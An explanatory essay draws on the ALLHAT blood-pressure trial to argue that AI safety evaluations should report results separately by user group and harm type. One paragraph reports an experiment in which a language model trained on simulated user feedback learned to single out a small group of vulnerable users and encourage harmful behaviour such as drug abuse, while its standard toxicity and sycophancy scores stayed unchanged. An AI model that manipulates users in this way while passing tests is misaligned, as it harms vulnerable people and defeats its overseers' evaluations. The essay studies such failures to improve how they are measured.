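# Subgroup harm hidden by averages: the ALLHAT trial and the case for breaking down AI safety results by group

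## How an average can hide a harm

ALLHAT, the Antihypertensive and Lipid-Lowering Treatment to Prevent Heart Attack Trial, was a large North American study of blood pressure drugs that ran from 1994 to 2002. One of its comparisons was between lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor (a drug that relaxes blood vessels), and chlorthalidone, an older and cheaper diuretic (a drug that makes the body shed salt and water). Patients who started on lisinopril had no more heart attacks or deaths from coronary heart disease than those who started on chlorthalidone. But among Black patients, those who started on lisinopril had 40% more strokes than those who started on chlorthalidone. AI developers face a similar problem when they test a system on thousands of conversations and publish one figure for all of them. Should they have to publish separate safety results for different kinds of users and different settings?

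In a randomised trial, chance decides which treatment each patient receives. *Errors in the implementation, analysis, and reporting of randomization* (Vorland, Brown and colleagues, 2021) explains that because the assignment does not depend on anything about the patient, in the long run it balances the treatment groups on every trait, including traits that nobody recorded. Researchers can then attribute a difference in results to the treatment, once they have allowed for luck. They often express the difference as a relative risk, the risk in one treatment group divided by the risk in the comparison group. A relative risk of 1.00 means no difference, and 1.40 means a risk 40% higher. They report the estimate with a confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, usually at the 95% level. *Major Outcomes in High-Risk Hypertensive Patients* (ALLHAT Officers and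 Coordinators, 2002) reported a relative risk of 1.40 for strokes among Black patients, with an interval from 1.17 to 1.68.

Stroke was a secondary outcome in ALLHAT, meaning that researchers planned to measure it but it was not the trial's main, or primary, outcome. Across all patients, the lisinopril group had 15% more strokes, so part of the problem was visible before anyone looked at subgroups. The trial had no placebo group, so the 40% figure compares lisinopril with a diuretic rather than with no treatment.

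The closest AI equivalent of a trial outcome is the result of a safety evaluation, which tests how often or how badly an AI system behaves harmfully. Testers typically send the system a set of prompts, have people or other AI models grade the responses, and report the share that were unsafe. Developers publish many of these results in a system card, a document released with a new model that describes its tests. An aggregate result is a single figure for all the people or items tested. A subgroup is a subset of the people or situations tested that shares a trait or condition. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) calls an evaluation disaggregated when it assesses and reports performance separately for different groups of people.

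### A small group in a large total

An overall rate is the sum of each group's share multiplied by that group's rate:

overall rate = (share₁ × rate₁) + (share₂ × rate₂) + …

Suppose that 2% of an assistant's users are harmed in 10% of their conversations, the other 98% are harmed in 0.2% of theirs, and everyone uses the assistant equally often. In a million conversations, the small group has 20,000, of which 2,000 cause harm, and everyone else has 980,000, of which 1,960 cause harm. The overall rate is 0.396%, but the small group has about half of the harmful conversations and faces fifty times the risk of other users. Someone who sees only the overall rate can't distinguish this assistant from one that harms every user in about 0.4% of conversations.

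The overall rate is also a poor guide to progress. Suppose the next version halves the majority's rate to 0.1% but raises the small group's rate from 10% to 14%. The overall rate falls from 0.396% to 0.378%, so the developer can truthfully report an improvement.

In a starker example from Barocas and colleagues, a system gets all 90 items from group A right and all 10 from group B wrong. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but it is useless to group B.

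This dilution also occurs in real AI conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer chat service of the AI company Anthropic. They measured "disempowerment potential", meaning a conversation's potential to leave users with false beliefs, or with value judgments and actions that are not really their own. The most common severe form, a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The combined rate of moderate and severe cases, across all forms, was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% in health and wellness, and under 1% in software development. Software made up about 40% of the traffic, which lowers any overall average.

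The 0.076% and the 8% differ in severity as well as in subject, so the fair comparison is between the 8% and the figure for software, which is still a wide gap. The study counts risky conversations, most of which may have injured nobody. Its accuracy check was also fairly loose, with over 95% of the AI grades falling within one step of a human's grade on a scale with only four steps. But Sharma and colleagues point out that at a rate of 0.076%, a service that handles a hundred million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

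The shares in the formula are shares of the test, which may differ from shares of the public. If a test includes nothing from the affected group, that group's share is zero, and its rate can rise to any level without changing the total. An experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, comes close to this. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, some of them in therapy-like conversations. In one version, only 2% of these users would reward the model for encouraging something harmful, such as drug abuse. The model learned to identify those users from clues in their background and encouraged the harmful behavior, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling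 people what they want to hear) were no different from those before training. Because the users were simulated and the model is tiny by current standards, the experiment shows that this pattern can arise but provides little evidence of how often it does. Breaking down the standard test scores by group would not have revealed the harm, because the tests did not include the affected group.

### Several harms in one score

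A total can also combine different kinds of harm, as when doctors merge several outcomes into one. Among Black patients in ALLHAT, the relative risk was 1.40 for stroke but only 1.19 for a combined cardiovascular outcome that counted strokes along with more common events, such as angina and heart failure.

AI safety scores routinely merge more than that. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 downloadable models on 3,489 harmful prompts in English and Chinese. Each prompt had its own checklist of harmful behaviours, with exemptions for legitimate content. The main measure, the unsafe rate, is the share of responses that showed at least one listed behaviour not covered by an exemption. Three of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and MiniMax-M3, had similar overall unsafe rates, between 18.6% and 20.9%. On radiological and nuclear prompts, their rates ranged from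 11.6% to 26.0%. On suicide and self-harm prompts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave unsafe responses 20.1% of the time and Kimi-K2.6 13.0%. A buyer choosing a model for a counselling service would care far more about the suicide and self-harm rates than the overall rate.

Broad categories could still hide differences between the models. The three models were within 0.3 percentage points of one another on crime and violence, but they differed by 8.3 points on animal welfare, one of its subcategories. Some of that difference is probably luck, because finer breakdowns leave fewer cases in each group. The 34 subcategories at that level average about a hundred prompts each, and Li and colleagues chose to display the ones where the models differed most.

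*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025), an older comparison, found a weakness shared by models with high and low overall scores. The average safety score across ten domains was 73.2%, and the six best models all scored above 83%, but none of those six gave safe responses to even half of the prompts on privacy and impersonation. A customer who picked the top model from the overall ranking would still have chosen one with this weakness.

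Merging harms into one score also determines how much each harm counts, usually without discussion. In a plain unsafe rate, a response that infringes copyright counts as much as one that helps somebody handle radioactive material. Some composite scores also mix models' behaviour with their developers' disclosure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares ten models on a composite safety score of this kind, and 13 of the 70 underlying values are estimates. It plays down the resulting ranking because the score mixes behaviour with disclosure. That seems right, since a developer could raise such a score by publishing more documents about an unchanged model.

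### A total that points the wrong way

The AI examples so far concern how often a system causes harm, whereas ALLHAT compared two treatments. A high rate of harm in a group does not show that one treatment is worse for that group than the other. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) notes that a group at high risk need not respond differently to treatment. For example, older people have more strokes than younger people on either drug, but that alone is no reason to prefer one drug.

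Comparisons can go wrong in a way that single rates cannot. Imagine two AI models, each tested on 1,000 conversations, with the number of harmful ones counted:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine conversations | 9 of 900 (1.0%) | 3 of 500 (0.6%) |
| Conversations with users in crisis | 20 of 100 (20%) | 75 of 500 (15%) |
| All conversations | 29 of 1,000 (2.9%) | 78 of 1,000 (7.8%) |

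Model B is safer than Model A both in routine conversations and with users in crisis, but its overall rate is more than twice as high. This is because users in crisis made up half of B's test and only a tenth of A's. With the same mix as A, B's overall rate would be about 2.0%, below A's 2.9%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Random assignment normally prevents it. If the odds of getting each drug are the same for Black patients as for everyone else, Black patients will make up about the same share of both treatment groups. The shares in the formula are then equal on the two sides, and subtracting one overall rate from the other gives

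overall difference = (share₁ × difference₁) + (share₂ × difference₂) + …

This is an average of the differences within the groups, so it must lie between the smallest and the largest. A drug that does worse in every group therefore does worse overall. The treatment groups can differ in size as long as they have a similar mix of patients. ALLHAT assigned 1.7 patients to the diuretic for each one assigned to lisinopril, but about 35% of the patients in both treatment groups were Black. The same reasoning holds for relative risks, with different weights. The overall relative risk of stroke, 1.15, falls between 1.40 for Black patients and 1.00 for the others.

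The protection depends on keeping those odds the same throughout. Vorland and colleagues describe a weight-loss study that first split people equally among three groups, two given different kinds of counselling and one given usual care. It then merged the counselling groups and split later recruits equally between counselling and usual care. The analysis pooled everyone, although early recruits had a two-in-three chance of counselling and later ones had a one-in-two chance. If the later recruits were heavier, for example, the usual-care group would tend to be heavier than the counselling group, which would bias the comparison.

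Adding up separate trials can hide a harm in the same way, even when each trial was properly randomised. Rücker and Schumacher (2008), in *Simpson's paradox visualized*, examined 42 trials of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug suspected of causing heart attacks. Added together, the trials had 86 heart attacks among 15,556 patients on the drug (0.55%) and 72 among 12,277 in the comparison groups (0.59%), so the drug looks slightly protective. The original analysis compared patients within each trial before combining the results, and it found that the odds of a heart attack were about 43% higher on the drug, with a confidence interval from 3% to 98%. Many of the trials had put far more patients on rosiglitazone than on the alternative, and many of those trials were short, with few heart attacks in either group. They added many low-risk patients to the rosiglitazone total, which lowered its overall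 heart attack rate. Later reanalyses found a smaller excess, mostly not statistically significant, so the example is better evidence that pooling can mislead than that the drug causes heart attacks. Such reversals are also uncommon. Rücker and Schumacher checked 157 other sets of trials and found that simple pooling changed the direction of the result in nine, and the effect was not statistically significant in any of those nine.

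But randomisation does not stop an average from hiding effects that differ between groups. A drug that helps half of its patients and harms the other half equally will show no average effect, however well the trial was run. *De-paradox Tree* (2026) treats this as a second source of Simpson's paradox, alongside an unbalanced third factor like the mix of cases above. When the mix is at fault, the subgroups agree with one another and contradict the total, whereas when effects differ, the subgroups disagree with one another. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) also applies the name Simpson's paradox to a result of the second kind. It tests whether language models became less fair on some traits after training meant to make them fairer on another. The pooled analysis found no such side effect, but separating the test items by context showed significant worsening on physical appearance, sexual orientation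 and disability in ambiguous contexts. This is closer to dilution than to reversal, and also closer to what happened in ALLHAT.

Comparisons between AI models often lack the protection that random assignment gives a trial. Testers can restore much of it by giving every model the same prompts, as Li and colleagues did. Figures from real use are harder to compare, because people choose which model to use and what to ask it. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, especially after May 2025, about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. They did not attribute the rise to the new models, because the kinds of users who submit ratings may have changed over the same months.

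Even with identical prompts, somebody has to decide what goes into the test. On LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from different models and vote for the better one, the visitors decide by writing the prompts. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found that 30% of those prompts are about software development or AI, and that models' relative standing shifts from one topic to another. A nurse and a programmer who read the overall ranking therefore both see a result weighted towards the programmer's questions. LMArena measures preference rather than safety, but an average safety score is also weighted towards the most common kinds of prompt in its test.

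## What the ALLHAT trial tested and found

When ALLHAT began in 1994, doctors knew that treating high blood pressure prevents strokes and heart attacks. Much of the evidence came from trials of diuretics and of beta-blockers, which slow the heart. Newer classes of drugs cost more, and nobody knew whether they protected patients any better. The US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored ALLHAT to find out. The trial compared the diuretic chlorthalidone with three newer drugs: lisinopril, amlodipine and doxazosin. Amlodipine is a calcium channel blocker, which relaxes arteries by keeping calcium out of the muscle in their walls. Doxazosin is an alpha-blocker, which relaxes arteries by blocking a nerve signal.

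The investigators stopped the doxazosin arm of the trial early, in 2000. *Major Outcomes in High-Risk Hypertensive Patients*, published in 2002, reports the main results for the 33,357 people who started on one of the other three drugs: 15,255 on chlorthalidone, 9,048 on amlodipine and 9,054 on lisinopril.

### Patients, drugs and outcomes

The participants came from 623 centres in the United States, Canada, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. All were at least 55 years old and had high blood pressure plus at least one other risk factor for heart disease, such as diabetes, smoking, or an earlier heart attack or stroke. The investigators excluded people with known heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly. The average age was 67. Women made up 47% of the participants, and Black people made up 35%. The comparison between lisinopril and chlorthalidone included 8,579 Black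 patients, a very large subgroup for a drug trial. The other 15,730 patients, whom the investigators called "nonblack", were mostly white and included many Hispanic people.

Nine in ten participants were already taking blood pressure drugs when they joined, and they switched directly to a study drug. The trial was double-blind, so neither patients nor their doctors knew which study drug a patient was taking. All the capsules looked alike, and the investigators also disguised the dose steps. Doctors could raise lisinopril from 10 mg a day to 20 and then 40. Chlorthalidone had only two doses, 12.5 mg and 25 mg, so its middle step repeated the first dose.

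The goal was a blood pressure below 140/90. If the highest dose of the study drug did not achieve this, the doctor could add atenolol (a beta-blocker), clonidine or reserpine (both of which dampen the nerve signals that raise blood pressure), and then hydralazine (which relaxes arteries). The usual add-ons did not include a diuretic because the trial was already testing one. *Major Outcomes* concedes that this made treatment in the lisinopril group "somewhat artificial", since in ordinary practice a doctor could have added a diuretic to lisinopril.

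Doctors could still prescribe low doses of the other study drug classes when they saw a medical need. At five years, about 16% of the lisinopril group were taking an ACE inhibitor with a diuretic, and 8.5% were taking a diuretic without an ACE inhibitor. About 73% of the lisinopril group were still taking an ACE inhibitor, and about 81% of the chlorthalidone group were still taking a diuretic. ALLHAT therefore compared two ways of starting treatment rather than two drugs in isolation. The analysts counted each patient in their randomly assigned group, whatever drugs they ended up taking. This intention-to-treat analysis keeps the balance that randomisation creates, but it also tends to make differences between drugs look smaller because some patients in each group end up on the other group's drug.

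Follow-up lasted 4.9 years on average. Doctors at the clinics reported heart attacks, strokes and other events, and staff at the trial's coordinating centre checked the reports against death certificates and hospital records. A committee also examined a sample of cases in more detail. It agreed with the clinic's diagnosis in 129 of 153 strokes, or 84%, and did so about as often in each treatment group. Mistakes that are equally common in every group usually make a real difference between drugs harder to detect, rather than creating a false one.

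The primary outcome combined deaths from coronary heart disease with non-fatal heart attacks. There were four main secondary outcomes:

- death from any cause
- stroke
- combined coronary disease, which added hospital treatment for angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart) and procedures to reopen or bypass blocked heart arteries
- combined cardiovascular disease, which added stroke, heart failure, other treated angina and disease of the leg arteries

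The investigators had also planned to compare results by sex, age, race and diabetes. These subgroups were prespecified, meaning chosen before anyone saw the results. A fifth comparison, between patients with and without existing coronary disease, came later.

### Lisinopril compared with chlorthalidone

The two drugs had nearly the same results on the primary outcome, which was a heart attack or death from coronary disease. Over six years, it occurred in 11.4% of the lisinopril group and 11.5% of the chlorthalidone group, a relative risk of 0.99. Deaths from all causes were also equal. The drugs differed on other outcomes, and several of these differences were larger among Black patients. The table gives the relative risks from *Major Outcomes*, with 95% confidence intervals. Figures above 1.00 mean more events on lisinopril.

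| Outcome | All patients | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack or coronary death (primary) | 0.99 (0.91–1.08) | 1.10 (0.94–1.28) | 0.94 (0.85–1.05) |
| Death from any cause | 1.00 (0.94–1.08) | 1.06 (0.95–1.18) | 0.97 (0.89–1.06) |
| Stroke | 1.15 (1.02–1.30) | 1.40 (1.17–1.68) | 1.00 (0.85–1.17) |
| Heart failure | 1.20 (1.09–1.34) | 1.32 (1.11–1.58) | 1.15 (1.01–1.30) |
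| Combined coronary disease | 1.05 (0.98–1.11) | 1.15 (1.02–1.30) | 1.01 (0.93–1.09) |
| Combined cardiovascular disease | 1.10 (1.05–1.16) | 1.19 (1.09–1.30) | 1.06 (1.00–1.13) |

The full excess of strokes among Black patients on lisinopril appears only when stroke, a secondary outcome, is broken down by race. Breaking down the primary outcome by race would not have revealed the problem. Black patients on lisinopril had 10% more heart attacks and coronary deaths than those on chlorthalidone, but the confidence interval runs from 6% fewer to 28% more, so chance could easily explain the difference.

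Across all patients, the six-year stroke rate was 6.3% on lisinopril and 5.6% on the diuretic chlorthalidone. This difference was a fairly weak warning, with a P value of 0.02. A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. The result was below the customary threshold of 0.05 but slightly above 0.0178, the stricter threshold the investigators had set for the primary outcome because the trial originally compared three drugs with the diuretic. The evidence against lisinopril was much stronger for combined cardiovascular disease, with a P value below 0.001. The overall results therefore gave readers good reason to prefer the diuretic, but did not show that the stroke excess was concentrated in one group.

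The investigators tested whether the drugs' relative effects differed by race, a difference known as an interaction. For stroke, the interaction had a P value of 0.01. If lisinopril's effect relative to chlorthalidone were the same in Black patients and everyone else, a gap at least as wide as the one between 1.40 and 1.00 would arise by chance in about one in a hundred trials. For combined cardiovascular disease, the P value was 0.04. *Outcomes in Hypertensive Black and Nonblack Patients* (Wright, Dunn and colleagues, 2005), a later and fuller analysis by race, reported the same relative risks and P values for these two outcomes. It also reported a relative risk of heart failure of 1.30 for Black patients and 1.13 for others, with no significant interaction. Lisinopril did worse than chlorthalidone on heart failure in both groups, so this part of its disadvantage was not specific to Black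 patients.

The interaction test matters because separate results for two subgroups can look more different than they are. Among patients without diabetes, those on lisinopril had 23% more strokes (confidence interval 5% to 44% more). Among patients with diabetes, those on lisinopril had 7% more (10% fewer to 28% more). Only the first result is statistically significant on its own, but the investigators found no significant interaction and treated the drugs' relative effects as consistent across the two groups.

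Age, like race, produced a significant interaction. For combined coronary disease, lisinopril's relative risk was 0.94 in patients under 65 and 1.11 in older ones, again with an interaction P value of 0.01. But the interaction was no longer significant when the analysts used patients' actual ages instead of splitting them at 65. A true effect of age should not depend so heavily on the choice of cutoff.

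Relative risks do not tell a patient how many extra strokes to expect. The previous section's formula for an overall difference gives a rough answer. The overall gap was 0.7 strokes per 100 patients over six years. Black patients made up about 35% of both treatment groups, and the others had a relative risk of 1.00, so nearly all of the gap must have come from Black patients:

0.7 ≈ (0.35 × extra strokes per 100 Black patients) + (0.65 × 0)

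This gives about 2 extra strokes for every 100 Black patients who started on lisinopril instead of chlorthalidone and stayed in the trial for six years. The true figure could be well above or below 2, since both the overall gap and the relative risk of 1.00 for non-Black patients are uncertain. But the estimate is close to three times the overall excess, so applying the overall figure to a Black patient would have badly underestimated the risk.

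The amlodipine results show that Black patients did not do worse on every newer drug. Compared with chlorthalidone, amlodipine had a relative risk of stroke of 0.93 both in Black patients and in everyone else. Its serious disadvantage was heart failure, which developed in 10.2% of the amlodipine group within six years, compared with 7.7% of the chlorthalidone group. Wright and colleagues found that this excess did not differ significantly by race. The excess of 2.5 cases per 100 patients is at least as large as the rough estimate of extra strokes among Black patients on lisinopril. It was visible in the overall heart failure rates but not in the primary outcome, which had a relative risk of 0.98.

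Chlorthalidone had drawbacks too. Among patients who began the trial without diabetes, 11.6% of those on chlorthalidone had blood sugar in the diabetic range after four years, compared with 8.1% on lisinopril. Low potassium was also more common on chlorthalidone, at 8.5% against 0.8%. *Major Outcomes* argues that these changes did not lead to more cardiovascular events or deaths during the trial. That is a fair reading, although five years is a short time to see the consequences of new diabetes.

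Lisinopril also caused more angioedema than chlorthalidone did. Angioedema is a sudden swelling under the skin that can block the airway. It is a known side effect of ACE inhibitors, and the investigators had chosen it in advance as a safety outcome. It occurred in 38 of 9,054 patients on lisinopril and 8 of 15,255 on chlorthalidone. *Major Outcomes* describes it in the discussion section as four times as frequent on lisinopril, but the counts give a ratio of eight. On lisinopril, 23 of 3,210 Black patients (0.7%) had angioedema, compared with 15 of 5,844 others (0.3%). These numbers are small, but the excess over chlorthalidone was statistically significant in both groups. The only patient who died of angioedema had been taking lisinopril.

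The investigators reported the results for Black patients openly, but a hurried reader could still miss them. The abstract of the 2002 paper gives the 15% stroke excess for all patients but not the difference by race, which appears in the main text and a figure. At the press conference, Wright (2002), in *Speaker's Remarks*, gave the overall results first and said they should apply to "almost every patient with hypertension". He then reported the 40% stroke excess among Black participants. The two statements are compatible because chlorthalidone was as good as or better than lisinopril for both groups on the outcomes he discussed. The breakdown by race showed that starting on lisinopril carried a greater risk for Black patients than for others, but it did not reverse the recommendation to start with a diuretic.

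### More strokes than on a diuretic

ALLHAT had no placebo group, so it could not test whether patients would have been safer without lisinopril. People often shorten its result to "lisinopril raised the risk of stroke in Black patients", which is misleading because it suggests that they would have been safer without it.

*Major Outcomes* cites pooled analyses of other, placebo-controlled trials in which ACE inhibitors reduced strokes by 30% and diuretics by 34%. For every 100 strokes on placebo, there would then be 70 on an ACE inhibitor and 66 on a diuretic, a ratio of about 1.06. On this evidence alone, one would expect slightly more strokes on lisinopril than on chlorthalidone. The result for patients who were not Black, a relative risk of 1.00 with an interval from 0.85 to 1.17, is consistent with that expectation, but the result for Black patients is clearly worse.

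The same figures allow a rough estimate of how lisinopril would have compared with placebo in ALLHAT. If chlorthalidone cut strokes by 34%, the overall relative risk of 1.15 implies about 76 strokes on lisinopril for every 100 on placebo, which is still a substantial benefit. The relative risk of 1.40 for Black patients implies about 92. On this estimate, lisinopril prevented some strokes in Black patients, but only about a quarter as many as chlorthalidone did.

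The estimate for Black patients is much less certain than the overall one. The confidence interval for the relative risk corresponds to between 77 and 111 strokes for every 100 on placebo, even before allowing for uncertainty about the 34%. The calculation also assumes that diuretics protect Black patients as well as they protected the people in the earlier trials. Wright said that ALLHAT was the first study to test whether ACE inhibitors prevent the cardiovascular complications of high blood pressure in Black patients, so the estimate could not be checked against a direct comparison with placebo. "Less protection" is the best description of the result, but ALLHAT does not rule out that lisinopril gave Black patients little or no protection against stroke.

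Lisinopril also did worse than amlodipine, which makes it unlikely that chlorthalidone was simply an unusually good drug for Black patients. *Stroke Outcomes Among Participants Randomized to Chlorthalidone, Amlodipine or Lisinopril in ALLHAT* (2014) reported that during the trial lisinopril was less effective than either of the other drugs at preventing strokes in Black patients. This remained true after the analysts allowed for differences in systolic blood pressure, the higher number in a reading. The same was true of women, although the evidence that the effect differed from that in men was weaker and came only from the comparison with amlodipine.

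Less protection can matter as much to a patient as a side effect, because a stroke that another available drug would have prevented is just as harmful as one caused by the drug. But the distinction affects what a doctor should do. A doctor has reason to stop treatment if a drug causes strokes, but to switch drugs if it only prevents fewer strokes than another drug would. Angioedema is different from both because lisinopril itself causes it.

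### The doxazosin arm

The excess of heart failure on doxazosin was larger than any difference between lisinopril and chlorthalidone in the table, and it also did not show up in the primary outcome. A monitoring board separate from the blinded trial staff regularly reviewed the unblinded results. In January 2000, after a median follow-up of 3.3 years, an independent review committee recommended stopping the doxazosin arm, and the head of the sponsoring institute agreed.

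By then 365 patients on doxazosin and 608 in the larger chlorthalidone group had had a heart attack or died of coronary disease. The relative risk was 1.03 (confidence interval 0.90 to 1.17), and total deaths did not differ significantly either. But *Major Cardiovascular Events in Hypertensive Patients Randomized to Doxazosin vs Chlorthalidone* (ALLHAT Collaborative Research Group, 2000) reported twice the risk of heart failure on doxazosin (relative risk 2.04, confidence interval 1.79 to 2.32). The four-year rates were 8.13% on doxazosin and 4.45% on chlorthalidone. Strokes were also 19% more common on doxazosin.

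Heart failure was counted as one component of combined cardiovascular disease, not as one of the four main secondary outcomes. The relative risk for the combined outcome was 1.25. The absolute gap was nearly the same for heart failure and the combined outcome, about 3.7 patients in every 100 over four years. The combined outcome diluted the relative risk, as it did for strokes among Black patients.

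The investigators found the harm by examining each outcome separately. Separating the patients by race would have added little, because the excess was similar in Black and other patients, in older and younger ones, and in those with and without diabetes. ALLHAT therefore supports a broader lesson than "report results by race," namely that a drug can match its rival on the main measure and still do much worse on another across these patient groups.

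The committee also considered that even if doxazosin reduced the primary outcome by the hoped-for 16% during the rest of the trial, there was only a 1% chance that the final result would show a significant benefit. There was therefore little reason to leave more than 9,000 people on a drug with a clear disadvantage. The monitoring board wanted the other arms to continue, and they ran until 2002.

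Misdiagnosis of mild cases cannot explain most of the excess in heart failure. Doctors might have diagnosed the condition too readily, since the original plan for checking diagnoses did not cover it. But after the excess appeared, a committee reviewed a sample of hospital cases and agreed with the clinic's diagnosis in 20 of 24, with similar agreement for both drugs. The excess was also nearly as large for heart failure that led to hospitalization or death, with a relative risk of 1.83.

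ALLHAT had no placebo group, which leaves the same uncertainty about doxazosin as about lisinopril. In an earlier trial of older people with high blood pressure, 4.4% of those on placebo developed heart failure over 4.5 years, roughly half the four-year rate on doxazosin in ALLHAT. But ALLHAT's patients had more risk factors. *Major Cardiovascular Events* concludes that the heart failure rate on doxazosin could be lower than, equal to or higher than the rate without treatment. The committee could act without resolving this because chlorthalidone was available and did better.

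### Follow-up to 23 years

When the trial ended in 2002, the investigators stopped supplying the study drugs but continued to track the participants through death records and Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. This was much cheaper than bringing patients back to clinics, but the records did not cover everyone, and the investigators had no blood pressure readings from after the trial.

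The first years of this follow-up gave mixed results for stroke. *Stroke Outcomes* counted strokes over a total of 8 to 13 years. After ten years, 13.7% of the lisinopril group and 13.2% of the chlorthalidone group had had a stroke, and the difference was no longer significant either overall or by race. *Mortality and Morbidity Among Individuals With Hypertension Receiving a Diuretic, ACE Inhibitor* (Yamal, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) summarises another analysis of the same period, which found more deaths from stroke in the lisinopril group, particularly among Black participants.

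Yamal and colleagues then extended the follow-up to up to 23 years. Their analysis of deaths covered 32,804 people, all but the 553 Canadians, whose records they could not trace. They estimated that 9.2% of the lisinopril group and 8.6% of the chlorthalidone group died of a stroke within 23 years. After adjustment for age, smoking, earlier illness and other traits recorded at the start, the relative risk with lisinopril was 1.19, with an interval from 1.03 to 1.37. For all strokes that led to death or a hospital stay, the relative risk was 1.11.

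Both results are fragile. Without the adjustment, the relative risk of death from stroke was 1.10, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.24, which includes 1, meaning no difference. Randomisation had already balanced the groups, so adjustment should not normally change the answer much, and a result that is significant only after adjustment deserves caution. Yamal and colleagues also compared the groups on many outcomes, which makes it more likely that at least one difference will look significant by chance. None of the differences was significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

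Results by race mostly agreed with the overall results. The one racial difference highlighted was in coronary disease rather than stroke. Among participants who were not Black, those who started on lisinopril had slightly fewer coronary deaths and hospital stays than those who started on chlorthalidone (relative risk 0.93, confidence interval 0.86 to 1.01). The interaction with race had a P value of 0.04, before any correction for the number of tests.

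The fading of the stroke difference is weak evidence that the original finding was a fluke. After 2002, participants could learn which drug they had been taking, and their own doctors chose what to prescribe next. By 2007, 44% of those who had started on chlorthalidone and 40% of those who had started on lisinopril had a prescription for a diuretic of the same general type as chlorthalidone. The two groups were by then receiving similar treatment, so their stroke rates should have converged whether or not lisinopril had protected Black patients less well during the trial. Yamal and colleagues found that the curves for stroke deaths separated around the fourth year and then ran roughly parallel, which suggests that most of the long-term difference arose while patients were still taking their assigned drugs.

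## Why Black patients did worse, and what doctors did with the result

The simplest explanation for the extra strokes is that lisinopril lowered blood pressure less than chlorthalidone, especially in Black patients. After one year, systolic pressure averaged 140.0 mm Hg (millimetres of mercury) on lisinopril and 136.9 on chlorthalidone. About 51% of the lisinopril group had reached the goal of below 140/90, compared with 58% of the chlorthalidone group. The gap later narrowed. Over the whole follow-up, according to *Major Outcomes*, systolic pressure averaged 2 mm Hg higher on lisinopril among all patients and 4 mm Hg higher among Black patients.

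The investigators tested this explanation with a statistical model that in effect compares patients on the two drugs who had the same recorded blood pressure. If the pressure gap accounted for all the extra strokes, the relative risk would fall to about 1.00. Among Black patients it fell only from 1.40 to 1.35, and among all patients from 1.15 to 1.12. At face value, the pressure gap explains about an eighth of the excess risk among Black patients.

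The true share is probably larger, because readings at occasional clinic visits are a poor record of a person's usual pressure. Someone whose pressure is normally 135 may have a reading of 150 on a stressful morning. Such errors put some low-risk people among the high readings and some high-risk people among the low ones, which makes the link between pressure and stroke look weaker than it is, an effect called regression dilution. If half of the variation in readings between patients were noise, the model would estimate the effect of each mm Hg at about half its true size and make only about half the correction it should. Doubling ALLHAT's correction would bring the relative risk for Black patients down to about 1.30.

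Clinic readings also miss blood pressure during sleep. *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* (Reddy, Ancha and colleagues, 2026) reports that high blood pressure at night affects more than 20% of White adults and 40% of Black adults in the United States, and that it may predict heart disease and strokes better than daytime pressure does. If lisinopril controlled night-time pressure less well than chlorthalidone did, the 4 mm Hg gap would understate the real difference.

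*Major Outcomes* therefore made a second estimate from outside evidence. In earlier trials and population studies, a systolic pressure 10 to 12 mm Hg lower was associated with 38% fewer strokes. If the effect is proportional, a gap of 4 mm Hg would produce 13% to 16% more strokes, far short of the observed 40%. This method somewhat understates the effect of pressure, because 38% fewer strokes at the lower pressure is the same as 61% more at the higher one. Compounding that larger figure gives 17% to 21% more strokes for a gap of 4 mm Hg, or roughly half of the excess. The confidence interval for the 40% figure starts at 17%, so pressure could conceivably explain nearly all of the true excess, but only if the trial had considerably overestimated that excess.

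### The add-on drugs

ALLHAT's rules about add-on drugs may have widened the blood pressure gap, because the standard additions to lisinopril were atenolol, clonidine and reserpine rather than a diuretic. Savage and Panofsky (2023), in *The Self-Fulfilling Process of Clinical Race Correction*, cite a hypertension specialist's argument that these drugs were better suited to chlorthalidone than to lisinopril.

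The argument depends on renin, an enzyme from the kidneys that starts a chain of reactions producing angiotensin II, a hormone that narrows blood vessels and makes the body retain salt. Diuretics cause the kidneys to release more renin, which partly undoes their effect on blood pressure. Atenolol reduces that release, so it works well with a diuretic. But lisinopril already blocks the same chain at a later step, so atenolol adds less when combined with it.

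Atenolol may have been a particularly weak addition for Black patients. *Antihypertensive Drug Therapy in Patients of African and South Asian Ethnicity* (Brewster, van Montfrans and colleagues, 2016) pooled trials that compared single drugs with placebo. In patients of African ethnicity, beta-blockers such as atenolol lowered systolic pressure by only about 4 mm Hg more than placebo did.

*Major Outcomes* accepts that the add-on rules may have raised blood pressure in the lisinopril group, "especially in the black subgroup". But Savage and Panofsky overstate the rules when they write that the trial prohibited diuretics in the lisinopril group. About a quarter of the patients in that group were taking one by the fifth year.

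Patients on amlodipine had the same standard add-on drugs available, and about as many of them took one, but Black patients in that group had no excess of strokes. The add-on rules therefore cannot explain the result by themselves. They could have mattered if lisinopril alone controlled blood pressure poorly in many Black patients, who then depended on the add-ons more than other patients did.

### Low renin

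The usual biological explanation is that Black patients with high blood pressure have less renin on average. With less renin, the body makes less angiotensin II, so a drug that blocks its production has less effect. Diuretics and calcium channel blockers do not depend on this system and should work as well as usual or better.

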